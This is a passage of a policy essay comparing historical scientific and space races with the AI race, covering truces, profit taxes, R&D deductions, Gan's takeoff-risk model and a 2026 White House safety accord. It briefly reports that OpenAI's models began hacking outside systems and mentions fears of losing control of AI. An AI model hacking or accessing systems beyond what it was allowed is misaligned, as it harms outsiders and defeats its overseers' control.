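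A truce was probably the only way for many of the public laboratories to stop racing, because any that slowed down alone would have lost parts of the genome to faster ones. Before Celera arrived, the two biggest laboratories, in Cambridge and St Louis, had competed in a friendly way, sharing every improvement and setting each other no targets. After it arrived, Sulston writes, some of the five largest laboratories did not care about beating Celera, but the others did, so all five "had to run at the same pace". Smaller groups in Germany, France and Japan could keep their chromosomes only if they met the new deadline.

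The DNA groups also reached an agreement over publication, but too late to affect the pace of the race. After Watson and Crick had found the double helix, Cambridge and King's agreed to publish separately in the same issue of *Nature*. The three papers appeared under a single heading, as Klug notes, but Watson and Crick still received most of the credit.

### Protecting scooped papers

Journals can promise, before anyone knows who will win, to let rivals share the credit. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has been willing to consider papers submitted within six months after a rival publishes the same finding. EMBO Press journals do not reject a paper under review because a competing one appears.

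This could have a large effect, because most of the citation gap Hill and Stein found came from editors' decisions. Their model gives an idea of the effect's size. In the invented project described earlier, with a three-in-four chance of a rival, both scientists work for 2.2 years if they expect the overall gap of 21 per cent. If they expect only the 4 per cent gap between papers in the same journal, they work for 2.8 years, almost as long as a scientist with no rival.

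That figure is optimistic because it assumes that scientists know about the promise and believe it. In the survey, they expected a much larger loss than the real one. A journal also cannot promise a scooped scientist a job or a Nobel Prize, which would matter far more than citations for a discovery like the double helix.

### Going to the Moon together

Kennedy suggested exploring space with the Soviet Union before he decided to race it to the Moon. He raised the idea in his inaugural address, and a committee of his science advisers studied the possibilities between February and April 1961. He kept making offers after the race began.

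| Date | Kennedy's offer | Soviet reply |
|---|---|---|
| June 1961 | A joint Moon landing, proposed to Khrushchev in Vienna | "No", then "Why not?", then a demand for disarmament first |
| March 1962 | Joint exploration of the Moon's surface without crews | Talks about smaller projects, such as weather satellites |
| September 1963 | A joint expedition to the Moon, proposed at the United Nations | Silence in public, then a vaguely positive answer on November 1 |

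In 1961 the Soviet Union was winning and had little reason to share. Khrushchev's demand for disarmament also had some logic, because the rockets that carried cosmonauts had been built to carry warheads. In 1962 he told an American magazine editor that a joint flight was technically possible and that only the rockets' military character prevented it, according to *The Partnership*, a history of later cooperation in space. Some historians think he also suspected a ploy to open up Soviet society and get at its technology, as Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) notes.

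The prospects were better in 1963. The two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before and had just signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. In August Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that without military uses, space was largely a matter of scientific prestige, "and even this was not very important". But the offer was rather casual. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger put it into a draft of the United Nations speech on impulse, forgetting that Kennedy had already proposed it in Vienna. Kennedy and Webb spent less than two minutes on the offer.

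Khrushchev discussed a joint flight with his son Sergei, an engineer, and they agreed that it would save a great deal of money and leave Soviet prestige intact. Sergei's memoirs are the main source for this conversation, so the account may be embellished. Khrushchev would have had to overrule the commanders of his missile forces, who firmly opposed the idea.

Kennedy had more trouble at home, as The Space Review recounts. Congress had voted billions of dollars to beat the Soviet Union, and he had not warned congressional leaders that he might prefer a partnership. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas". Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion. Kennedy's offer to cooperate had weakened the case for funding a race, and the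 Soviet Union had given up nothing in return.

Kennedy persisted, and on November 12 he ordered Webb to prepare detailed proposals for a joint landing. He was assassinated ten days later. Congress soon barred NASA from spending money on any international Moon programme, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Imagining a World Where Soviets and Americans Joined Hands on the Moon*. Khrushchev had no personal relationship with President Johnson, and he lost power the following October.

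If both governments had agreed to cooperate, they would probably have reached the Moon later. Frye, the RAND analyst, studied the proposal in early 1964 and thought that combining American and Soviet equipment would cost more and delay a landing until well into the 1970s. He considered the delay a drawback, though anyone who wanted to slow the race would have welcomed it. He also saw a risk that the Soviet Union would use the talks to hold up NASA while continuing alone, but he doubted this would happen because he saw no sign of a serious Soviet effort to land people on the Moon.

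The United States and the Soviet Union began serious talks about flying together only after Apollo 11. In 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz in orbit, after their crews had trained together. Both governments could be generous by then because the United States had won the Moon race six years earlier.

### When rivals accept a tie

A truce, a joint flight or a journal's promise to scooped authors reduces how much a competitor can gain by finishing first. Information about rivals and Bragg's order did not make winning less attractive. Watson and Crick wanted the structure of DNA as much after fourteen months away from it as before, and they went straight back to work when Bragg let them.

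Competitors will agree to such an arrangement only if each prefers a tie to carrying on. Collins and Venter both did in 2000, because each could still lose. They also had an audience willing to call the result a draw, and a president and a prime minister to announce it. In 1961 the Soviet Union would have given up its lead by agreeing to a tie. By 1963 Khrushchev may have liked the idea, but members of Congress had funded the Moon program to win and did not want a tie.

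A tie must also be agreed early to prevent teams from cutting corners. When Collins and Venter agreed to a truce, the public project had already taken most of its DNA from one donor, and its scientists were left with only seven weeks to prepare their draft. If the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to a joint Moon programme in 1963, the pressure to beat the Soviet Union could have ended more than three years before the Apollo 1 fire and the Soyuz 1 crash.

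## Would a tax on profits slow a competitor who wants to be first?

A tax on profits could slow a competitor who wants to be first, but probably only by leaving it short of money. If a company can fund all the work it wants and deduct the cost from its taxable profits, the tax may even make it work harder. No government imposed a special profit tax on competitors in any of the historical races, and most of them had no profits to tax, so these conclusions come from a simple model and from studies of how ordinary taxes affect research.

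### What the tax does to the prize

Suppose the company that wins a race gains money M and a non-monetary prize R, such as credit or a place in history. R is the sum of money the company would give up to have that prize. A company that puts in effort e wins with probability p(e) and pays c(e), whether it wins or loses. Each further unit of effort adds less to its chances than the one before. Without a tax, its expected payoff is

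p(e)(M + R) − c(e)

The company should keep adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it is worth. That happens when

p′(e)(M + R) = c′(e)

where p′ is the extra chance of winning from one more unit of effort, and c′ is what that unit costs. A larger prize justifies more effort.

Now suppose the government taxes the winner's money at rate t and does not let anyone deduct costs. The payoff becomes p(e)[M(1 − t) + R] − c(e), and the company stops when

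p′(e)[M(1 − t) + R] = c′(e)

A competitor whose profits are taxed at rate t behaves as if the prize had shrunk to M(1 − t) + R, because the tax reduces the profit M but not the prestige R.

Governments usually tax profits rather than revenue, however, so companies can deduct at least some of their costs. If they can deduct everything, the payoff is

(1 − t)[p(e)M − c(e)] + p(e)R

The best effort is where (1 − t)[p′(e)M − c′(e)] + p′(e)R = 0. Dividing by (1 − t) and rearranging gives

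p′(e)[M + R/(1 − t)] = c′(e)

With a profits tax at rate t, the effective prize is M + R/(1 − t), where M is the money and R is the value the company places on credit for the discovery. This is larger than the prize without a tax. At a rate of 25 per cent, the government in effect pays a quarter of the company's costs and takes a quarter of its winnings, so the tax doesn't change the incentive for a company that wants only money. But credit isn't taxed, so a company that wants credit keeps all of it while bearing only three quarters of the costs.

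This table shows the effective prize when the full prize is worth 100 and the tax rate is 25 per cent:

| Money (M) | Non-monetary prize (R) | No tax | Tax, no costs deductible | Tax, all costs deductible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 106.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 95 | 126.7 |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. To calculate effort from them, we make the simplest assumption, that each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two identical competitors then each spend a quarter of the effective prize, which is 25 without a tax. With a tax and full deductions, each spends 26.7 if the prize is mostly money and 31.7 if it is mostly glory.

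A tax need not discourage people from competing. *Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) shows when taxing firms that lobby for a prize would leave their efforts unchanged. *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) notes that a corporate tax should not change how much a firm's inventors put into their work if the firm can deduct the full cost of that work. When competitors also want a non-monetary prize, such as being first, the tax might even increase their effort.

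### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the company does not mind risk, that the tax leaves the value of the glory unchanged, and that both competitors face the same tax. It also assumes that the company can afford as much effort as it wants and will stay in the race.

The least realistic assumption may be that a loser can use its deductions. In the example where the prize is mostly glory, each company spends 31.7 for an even chance of winning 20, so it expects to lose money. It needs money from elsewhere to afford this, and the deduction helps only if it has other profits to deduct the loss from. A start-up with no other profits would owe no tax even if it won, because its costs would exceed its winnings, so the tax would not affect its effort. If the prize is mostly money and only the winner can use the deduction, each start-up spends 24.6, almost the same as without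 a tax.

Celera lost money in 2000, so on its own it would have owed no profits tax that year. But its parent company could have paid less tax if the rules allowed it to deduct Celera's losses from its other earnings.

A tax might still keep some competitors out of the race. In the example with two identical companies, each expects to gain 25 from taking part without a tax. The tax reduces this to 20 if the prize is mostly money and to 23.75 if it is mostly glory, whether or not costs are deductible. But a general profit tax also makes a company's other projects less profitable, so it gives the company little reason to leave the race for a different business. A tax on the race alone would give it more reason to leave.

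A penalty that directly slows a competitor works whether the competitor wants profit or wants to be first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race in which a careful team can slow down a careless one but slows itself down too. In one case, careless teams work one and a half times as fast and the final prize is large. If carelessness then has a 33 to 78 per cent chance of causing disaster, the teams become careless even though they would all do better by being careful. Penalties can help in that range. When the risk is lower, carelessness is better for everyone in the model, and penalties only hold back useful work.

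### How much of the cost is deductible

Real tax systems often allow deductions for only part of a cost, or make companies wait for them. If a company can deduct a share d of its costs, its effective prize is

[M(1 − t) + R] / (1 − td)

This is smaller than M + R only when d is less than M/(M + R), so the tax slows a company only if the deductible share of its costs is smaller than money's share of its prize. The tax rate affects the size of the change but not its direction. If money is 80 per cent of the prize, a company slows down when it can deduct less than 80 per cent of its costs. If money is only 20 per cent of the prize, it speeds up when it can deduct more than 20 per cent.

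Until 2022, American companies could deduct all their research and development (R&D) costs in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction for domestic R&D over six tax years, with only a tenth in the first. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) calculates that a company spending $304 million on R&D used to save $63.8 million in tax. Under the new rule the saving was worth $53.0 million in present value, or 83 per cent as much. By the formula, a tax with this rule would weaken the incentive to race only for companies that got more than 83 per cent of their prize in money.

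The United States has since restored the immediate deduction for domestic R&D, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that had criticised the 2022 rule. Companies must still spread the deduction for foreign R&D over 15 years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, roughly what Cowx and colleagues' figures imply, a deduction spread over 15 years is worth about 60 per cent of an immediate one. A higher tax on profits would therefore discourage foreign R&D more than domestic R&D.

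Some sacrifices are never tax-deductible, such as the evenings and weekends a scientist gives up to beat a rival. The more a race depends on these sacrifices, the closer it comes to the case without deductions, where a tax can only weaken the incentive.

### When the tax cuts the budget

The main exception to the calculation is that even a competitor who cares only about glory has to pay for the work, so a tax can slow it by reducing what it can spend.

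The two companies are again competing for a prize of 20 in money and 80 in glory, but this time neither has any money of its own. Each would like to spend 25, but investors cannot share in the glory, so they will put in no more than they expect to get back. Each company has an even chance of winning the 20, so it can raise only 10.

| Treatment of costs under a 25% tax | Most that each company can raise |
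|---|---|
| No tax | 10 |
| No deductions | 7.5 |
| Only the winner can use the deduction | 8.6 |
| The loser also gets full value for the deduction | 10 |

The tax can reduce the budget by up to a quarter, even though the company wants to win almost as much as before. But it has no effect if companies that lose the race can use their deductions in full, because the government then shares the investors' losses as well as their gains.

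Deductions matter in the same way to a company that pays for its research from current profits. If it earns 100, spends it all on the race and deducts the full amount immediately, it owes no tax. If it can deduct only a tenth of its spending in the first year, a 25 per cent tax leaves it about 77 to spend.

The American rule change of 2022 provides a fairly direct test of the budget effect. It made companies pay more tax sooner but left the tax rate alone. The first companies to face the rule were those whose financial year ended in December 2022. Cowx and colleagues compared them with similar companies whose year had ended between September and November. The rule raised the share of income that affected companies paid in cash taxes by 9.6 percentage points, from an average of about 20 per cent.

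Their R&D fell by 4.5 per cent on average compared with the other companies, and by 11.6 per cent among those that did the most research for their size. Companies that had trouble raising money cut their R&D, while those that could raise it easily largely maintained theirs and reduced share buybacks and capital spending instead. This is what one would expect if the tax reduced R&D mainly by leaving companies with less money to spend. But the study covers only the first year, and companies may not have had time to adjust fully because many executives had expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect.

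Evidence from Germany also suggests that taxing profits reduces R&D. Each German municipality sets its own rate for a local tax on business profits, which averaged 17 per cent. In *Profit Taxation, R&D Spending, and Innovation*, Lichter, Löffler and colleagues (2022) used about 7,300 changes in these rates to compare R&D at plants in towns that raised the tax with R&D at other plants in the same region and sector. They estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the tax rate reduces R&D spending by 1.15 per cent and patents by 0.65 per cent, so raising the rate from 17 to 18 per cent would reduce R&D spending by about 7 per cent and patents by about 4 per cent. Their published version, Lichter, Löffler and colleagues (2025), uses more than 10,000 tax changes and again finds a sizeable fall in both.

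This is a large effect for a tax on profits. In the 2022 paper, Lichter and colleagues explain it with a model in which a company can deduct the interest on its loans but not the cost of the research or the return it owes to shareholders. A company that cannot borrow has to rely on shareholders' money, so the tax should affect it more. Plants with poorer access to credit did cut their R&D more.

Two of their other findings suggest that the tax would slow a race less than the fall in spending implies. Plants that spent more of their budget on basic research responded less to the tax. Plants also cut their less skilled research staff but kept their scientists and engineers. The first finding might reflect a wish for priority, since basic research is where scientific credit usually matters most, but Lichter and colleagues did not measure motives. They attribute the second finding to the difficulty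 of replacing people who know the firm's work.

A tax would put little financial pressure on a competitor with spare money or another backer, such as Celera after its share sale of March 2000. The same was true of the funding cuts in the earlier races.

### Do inventors respond to money?

The budget effect would matter less if the people doing the work worked mainly for money, because a tax could then make them lose interest. Several economists have studied how inventors and scientists respond to taxes and pay, but they counted patents, inventors or job offers and did not measure how soon somebody reached a particular goal, as a study of a race would. They also did not record whether inventors had close rivals or how much they wanted to finish first.

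Akcigit and colleagues tracked Americans who had patented since 1920 and compared their output with the taxes in their states, mostly between 1940 and 2000. Because states may change their taxes in response to the local economy, the team also ran the comparison using only changes from federal tax law. When companies could keep 1 per cent more of their profit after tax, inventors who worked for companies produced about 0.5 per cent more patents. Independent inventors showed no clear response to corporate tax.

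The effect on whole states was much larger. A state that let companies keep 1 per cent more of their profit had 1.3 to 2.8 per cent more patents. Nearly all of this came from inventors and research moving between states rather than people inventing more. Moving does not necessarily slow a race, since the same people can continue their work in a state with lower taxes.

Personal income tax had more effect on how much people invented. Inventors who could keep 1 per cent more of their income produced about 0.8 per cent more patents. So inventors in general care about money, even if some famous ones seem not to have. The average quality of their patents hardly changed, and they responded less to taxes when they lived near many others in the same field.

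The inventors at the front of a race are not average, however. Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked American patents to the tax records of 1.2 million inventors and found that the best-paid 1 per cent earned more than 22 per cent of all inventors' income. They then built a model of how people choose whether to become inventors. If people know their own ability when they choose, the model gives

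number of inventors ∝ (1 − t)^1.26

total innovation, weighted by quality ∝ (1 − t)^0.26

A 40 per cent tax on inventors' earnings would reduce the number of inventors by 48 per cent compared with no tax, but would reduce innovation by only 12.5 per cent. Those who left would mostly be the least productive, because the most productive would still earn far more than they could elsewhere.

If success depends mostly on luck, the same tax would reduce innovation by 9.4 per cent when people dislike risk and by 70.5 per cent when they don't mind it. Bell and colleagues add that when the rewards are so uncertain, people must be choosing the career partly for its non-monetary benefits, but those people might instead be overestimating their chances. All these figures are predictions from the model, which nobody has tested against actual career choices, and they concern who becomes an inventor rather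 than how fast inventors work.

There is more direct evidence that some scientists will give up money for non-monetary rewards. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had received several job offers after finishing their postdoctoral training. He compared the offers each person had received, rather than salaries across people, because the most able scientists tend to get both better pay and more interesting work. Jobs that offered more opportunity to do science paid less, even when he excluded universities.

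An income tax reduces what a biologist gives up in this exchange. At a rate of 25 per cent, a biologist who accepts a salary $10,000 lower loses only $7,500 in take-home pay, and pays no tax on the satisfaction or credit gained in return. A company gets the same kind of tax saving when it can deduct what it spends pursuing glory. But the offers don't show how hard the biologists worked once they had taken the job, and some may have accepted less because a record of good science would earn them more later.

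## How far do these cases carry over to the race in AI?

The AI race most resembles Celera's side of the genome race, in which private investors paid for the work and the people doing it wanted credit as well as money. AI developers need far more capital than Celera did, so their work should slow more if investors take fright. But governments now want to win the race too, so they are less likely to end funding, as Congress did for Boeing's airliner.

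### What the competitors want

Whether a tax on profits would slow AI developers depends partly on how much of their prize is money. Basu (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These figures show what investors hope for, but the people running the companies may also want other things, as Venter did.

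Governments discuss the AI race mostly in terms of security and the economy. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the American plan of July 2025 treated winning the race as essential to both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain the fear behind the security argument. Some writers think that the first country to build an AI far more capable than people could take over the world. Rivals might race to prevent such a takeover even if it would never have happened. In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build such an AI first.

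National prestige is harder to isolate as a motive, because an official who promises "leadership" may be thinking of money, security or rank. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't specify what the winner gains. But Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" and asked Congress to write the new name into law. The change is hard to explain except as a wish to impress, since renaming the technology doesn't make anyone safer or richer.

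Barnhart sees prestige as a motive in China's behaviour too. In 2017 the Chinese government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. If it had wanted only a military advantage, it would have had good reason to keep quiet, since the announcement might provoke the United States into spending more. A public goal made China look like a confident challenger, much as Kennedy's speech about the Moon had done for the United States. Barnhart acknowledges that the goal could also rally people at home, so prestige isn't the only explanation.

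The companies seem to care about scientific priority as well. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and dated its model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release. But a famous result also advertises the model that produced it, so a company may seek credit partly for profit. Celera's publicity advisers also connected credit with profit when they said the company could not be seen to lose.

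Money therefore seems to be the largest part of the prize for the companies, though not for the governments behind them. If so, by the earlier calculation, a profit tax with full deductions would make the companies only slightly more eager to race, and its effect on their funding would matter more.

### Was DeepSeek a Sputnik moment?

Barnhart wondered in 2022 why the US government had not answered China's plan with a large national programme. One possible reason was the lack of a "Sputnik moment", a Chinese success so visible and easy to understand that everyone would see the United States losing its lead. If one came, Barnhart expected politicians to favour dramatic projects that the public could follow. Barnhart also noted that AI was an awkward subject for a prestige race because laymen often couldn't see or understand its breakthroughs.

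In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. People who could not have followed the research could try R1 in a free app, much as people in 1957 could hear Sputnik on their own radios.

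The comparison is weaker in other respects. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, while R1 caught up with a product that an American company already sold. Nvidia's shareholders also worried more about profit than national rank, since DeepSeek's low costs suggested that developers might need fewer chips.

The government also did not respond with a program like Apollo. It tried to help private companies go faster, partly by removing rules. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, for example, told officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's past orders and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from inconsistent state laws. These measures cost little and offer no public spectacle. The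 government may have felt no need for a showpiece because private companies were already spending so much. Barnhart had suggested that reliance on private industry might explain the government's earlier inaction.

DeepSeek's release thus caused alarm, as Sputnik had, but did not lead to a similar policy response. It is stronger evidence that prestige can draw attention to a race than that prestige decides how governments spend.

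### No finish line

AI developers have no agreed finish line. Everyone could see when the Moon race was over, and even the genome race ended with an announcement at the White House. AI developers often name artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people) as the finish line, but Rendall and colleagues note that a few experts think it has already arrived. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters now expect it much sooner.

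Without a finish line, a company that is a few months late can still compete for the next milestone, so it has less reason to spend everything on the current one. But its funders can never declare victory and spend less, as NASA's could in 1969. A government that wanted to slow the race with a tax would have to keep the tax indefinitely, and each new milestone would give companies another reason to lobby against it. On balance, this probably makes financial levers weaker than they were in the historical races.

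### The need for private capital

Celera had $1.1 billion when its share price fell, so it could ignore the stock market for years. OpenAI was seeking about 27 times that amount in one funding round in September 2026. Investors can't share in the glory of being first, so they should supply less money if they expect less profit. Financial levers are therefore stronger in AI than in any of the historical races, except perhaps the supersonic airliner, where Boeing could not go on without funding from Congress.

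The effect would be uneven, however. Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses and deduct the cost from those profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on outside investors. A tax that deterred investors might therefore change who leads without slowing the leader much.

Private investors are more likely than governments to stop funding AI, because they can sell and most of them want only the money. Governments that wanted Concorde kept paying for it, and Trump wants American AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he supports building data centres quickly despite local objections.

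### Accidents that harm other people

An AI accident can harm people who never joined the race, whereas Pauling's mistake hurt mainly Pauling, and the people who died in Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 belonged to the programmes that had taken the risks. According to a New York Times report that Basu summarises, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's prospectus warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

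This difference makes a profit tax a weaker tool for safety. The tax takes the same share from a careful company as from a careless one, and it gives neither a reason to protect outsiders. Making a company pay for the damage it causes would work better for harm such as a hacked network, but it would work badly for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, because the company could not pay in full.

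### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

The economist Li Gan has tried to estimate how much faster rival developers go than they would under a common rule. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs compete during a "takeoff period". Unlike the real race, the modeled race has a finish line. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

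Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Its payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total danger from all three labs over the takeoff period, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is the discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month. B is what the lab is worth if it survives, whoever wins. Π is the extra prize for commercial leadership, worth three times B, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

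Suppose one lab could finish a month sooner. It would gain 0.25 per cent from getting its money earlier and another 2.5 per cent from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75 per cent in all. Its research produces a third of the total danger. That danger threatens all three labs, but each lab considers only the threat to itself. If V is the amount by which H would fall if all three took another month, a single lab weighs only V/3 against its gain. It will therefore slow down only if V is at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. In general the condition is

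V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value (a half).

A common rule moves all the labs together. Somebody still wins the prize, but nobody gains an advantage by hurrying, and the rule takes account of the danger to everyone in the industry. It keeps slowing the labs until V has fallen to r, which is 0.25 per cent. Gan's calculations then give these results:

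| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research. He then chose κ to make labs in the model do the same. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that share if the other numbers were right, but it can't test whether competition makes AI developers hurry.

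In the calculated 69-month scenario, the labs come close to halting capability research, cutting the share of computing power they spend on it by a factor of about 800. They still finish within six years because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, which multiplies it nearly 3,000 times. The version with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine as a policy, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe close to a half.

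In the model, delay helps only because safety research continues in the meantime and makes later systems less dangerous. If safety researchers learned nothing, waiting would just prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

In Gan's model, how much of the haste the contest explains depends on which cause he removes first. If he starts with the reward for speed, 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each lab count all the danger its research causes, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. If that chance is below about 12 per cent, the model can explain why labs spend half their computing power on research without assuming a contest, because the labs have so little reason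 to wait. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan argues that the chance in his model should be higher than in general forecasts, since it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

### What the model implies for money

Gan does not discuss taxes, but his equations show roughly how much time a shortage of money might buy. With his numbers, the length of the takeoff is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

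where x is the percentage of computing power that goes to research. If a lab cuts its research by a quarter, it finishes less than two months later. If it cuts research by half, it finishes four months later. The delay is short partly because doubling the research only makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, so halving it costs less than one might expect. The labs' computing power also keeps growing. If a lack of capital made it double every year instead of every six months, the takeoff would still last only about 22 months.

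In this model, a tax on everything the labs earn would not change their incentives, because it would shrink Π and B in the same proportion. But if a tax took two-thirds of Π, the leader's extra prize, and none of B, labs would cut research from 50 to about 8 per cent and take 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 per cent. These figures assume the whole prize is money, since a tax could not reduce any part that is credit. Such a tax would also be hard to design, because a tax office would have to decide which of a company's profits came from being ahead.

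### Would open publication end the race?

In Gan's model, open publication slows the labs as much as a common rule does. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would bring every lab's finish forward equally, so a lab would gain from speed only by getting its money sooner. That gain and the danger would both depend on the labs' combined research, and each lab, weighing one against the other, would choose the pace that a common rule would set.

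Gan lists several reasons why publication would fall short in practice. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until then, labs may hold some work back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The second problem arose in the genome race, where Celera kept its own data private while using the public project's, and neither side slowed down.

Another difficulty is that if the labs want credit, open publication could leave the race for priority as it was. Gan's prize is commercial, and open publication would remove much of the race for profit because a company cannot easily profit from a lead that it gives away. But scientists win priority by publishing first, and the DNA groups raced even though they all meant to publish what they found.

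### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some technology executives had suggested slowing the development of the most advanced AI because of the risk of losing control of it, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

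The one-page accord lists four layers of protection that each company should have. The company should monitor its models during training and use, and "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent auditor should assess them, and a board committee should oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start".

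Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and leaves each lab free to choose how fast it works. The wording of the four layers supports him, since they cover monitoring, repairs and audits but set no limit on research. They do require companies to fix the problems they find, which could delay a particular AI model. Gan's model leaves out such delays, but the four layers do not require a company to stop training while it makes repairs.

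The accord might still make the race safer. When Gan raised the share of computing power that each lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it was 4 per cent. The gain was limited because the labs responded by raising the share they devote to research from 50 to 75 per cent. But this would leave no computing power for customers, and a company that needs revenue and investors could hardly do that. Gan acknowledges that he left revenue from customers out of the labs' payoff, so he probably exaggerates how far they would undo the benefit of extra safety work.

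A voluntary promise to go slower would not achieve much either. If one lab adopted the pace of the common rule, the other two would reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry would get 27 per cent of the benefit of all three slowing down. The signatories say it may make sense to turn their steps into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company to set its own pace. Collins and Venter shared the prize by agreeing to a joint announcement, but the accord has no such provision.

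### Is the space race a good model?

In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel argues that Sputnik and the Moon landing brought no direct military or economic benefit, yet each became a symbol of the power and appeal of a political system. He thinks AI carries similar weight because the United States and China will influence how armies use it, how governments watch or serve their citizens, and how far scientists alter human genes. He doubts that China will cooperate on any of this. He also thinks that two nearly equal powers would lower each other's standards, so he wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can.

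Inga Ulnicane, a scholar of technology policy, takes the opposite side in *Against the new space race* (2023). She objects to treating AI as a contest between nations and wants more emphasis on cooperation that benefits people. Rendall and colleagues worry more about what happens if someone wins. The Soviet Union lost little more than prestige when Americans reached the Moon first, but if the winner of an AI race loses control of its AI, both sides lose. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

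The history of the space race gives some support to that last warning. Soviet leaders did not take the Moon race seriously for three years, and American publicity and rockets helped to change their minds. Drexel could reply that the two countries cooperated in 1975, after one of them had clearly won. But a country that led in AI would have no clear finish line and might never feel safe enough to relax. There is also little evidence on whether a larger American lead would make Chinese developers more careful, since even the online experiment with paired players gave only weak evidence that falling behind made people reckless.

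Barnhart is more hopeful, arguing that a government in a prestige race can choose its projects more freely than one in an arms race, because the project only has to be impressive and easy to understand. Two countries that wanted admiration for their AI could compete to solve social problems that had seemed intractable, without directly threatening each other. Kennedy had looked for such a project and said he would have chosen desalting the ocean over space if it had been as dramatic.

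The space race is least useful as a guide to how the AI race is funded. Congress approved NASA's budget and could have ended Apollo by refusing to fund it. No single body funds AI, and the developers that depend most on outside investors are racing against companies that can fund their own work.
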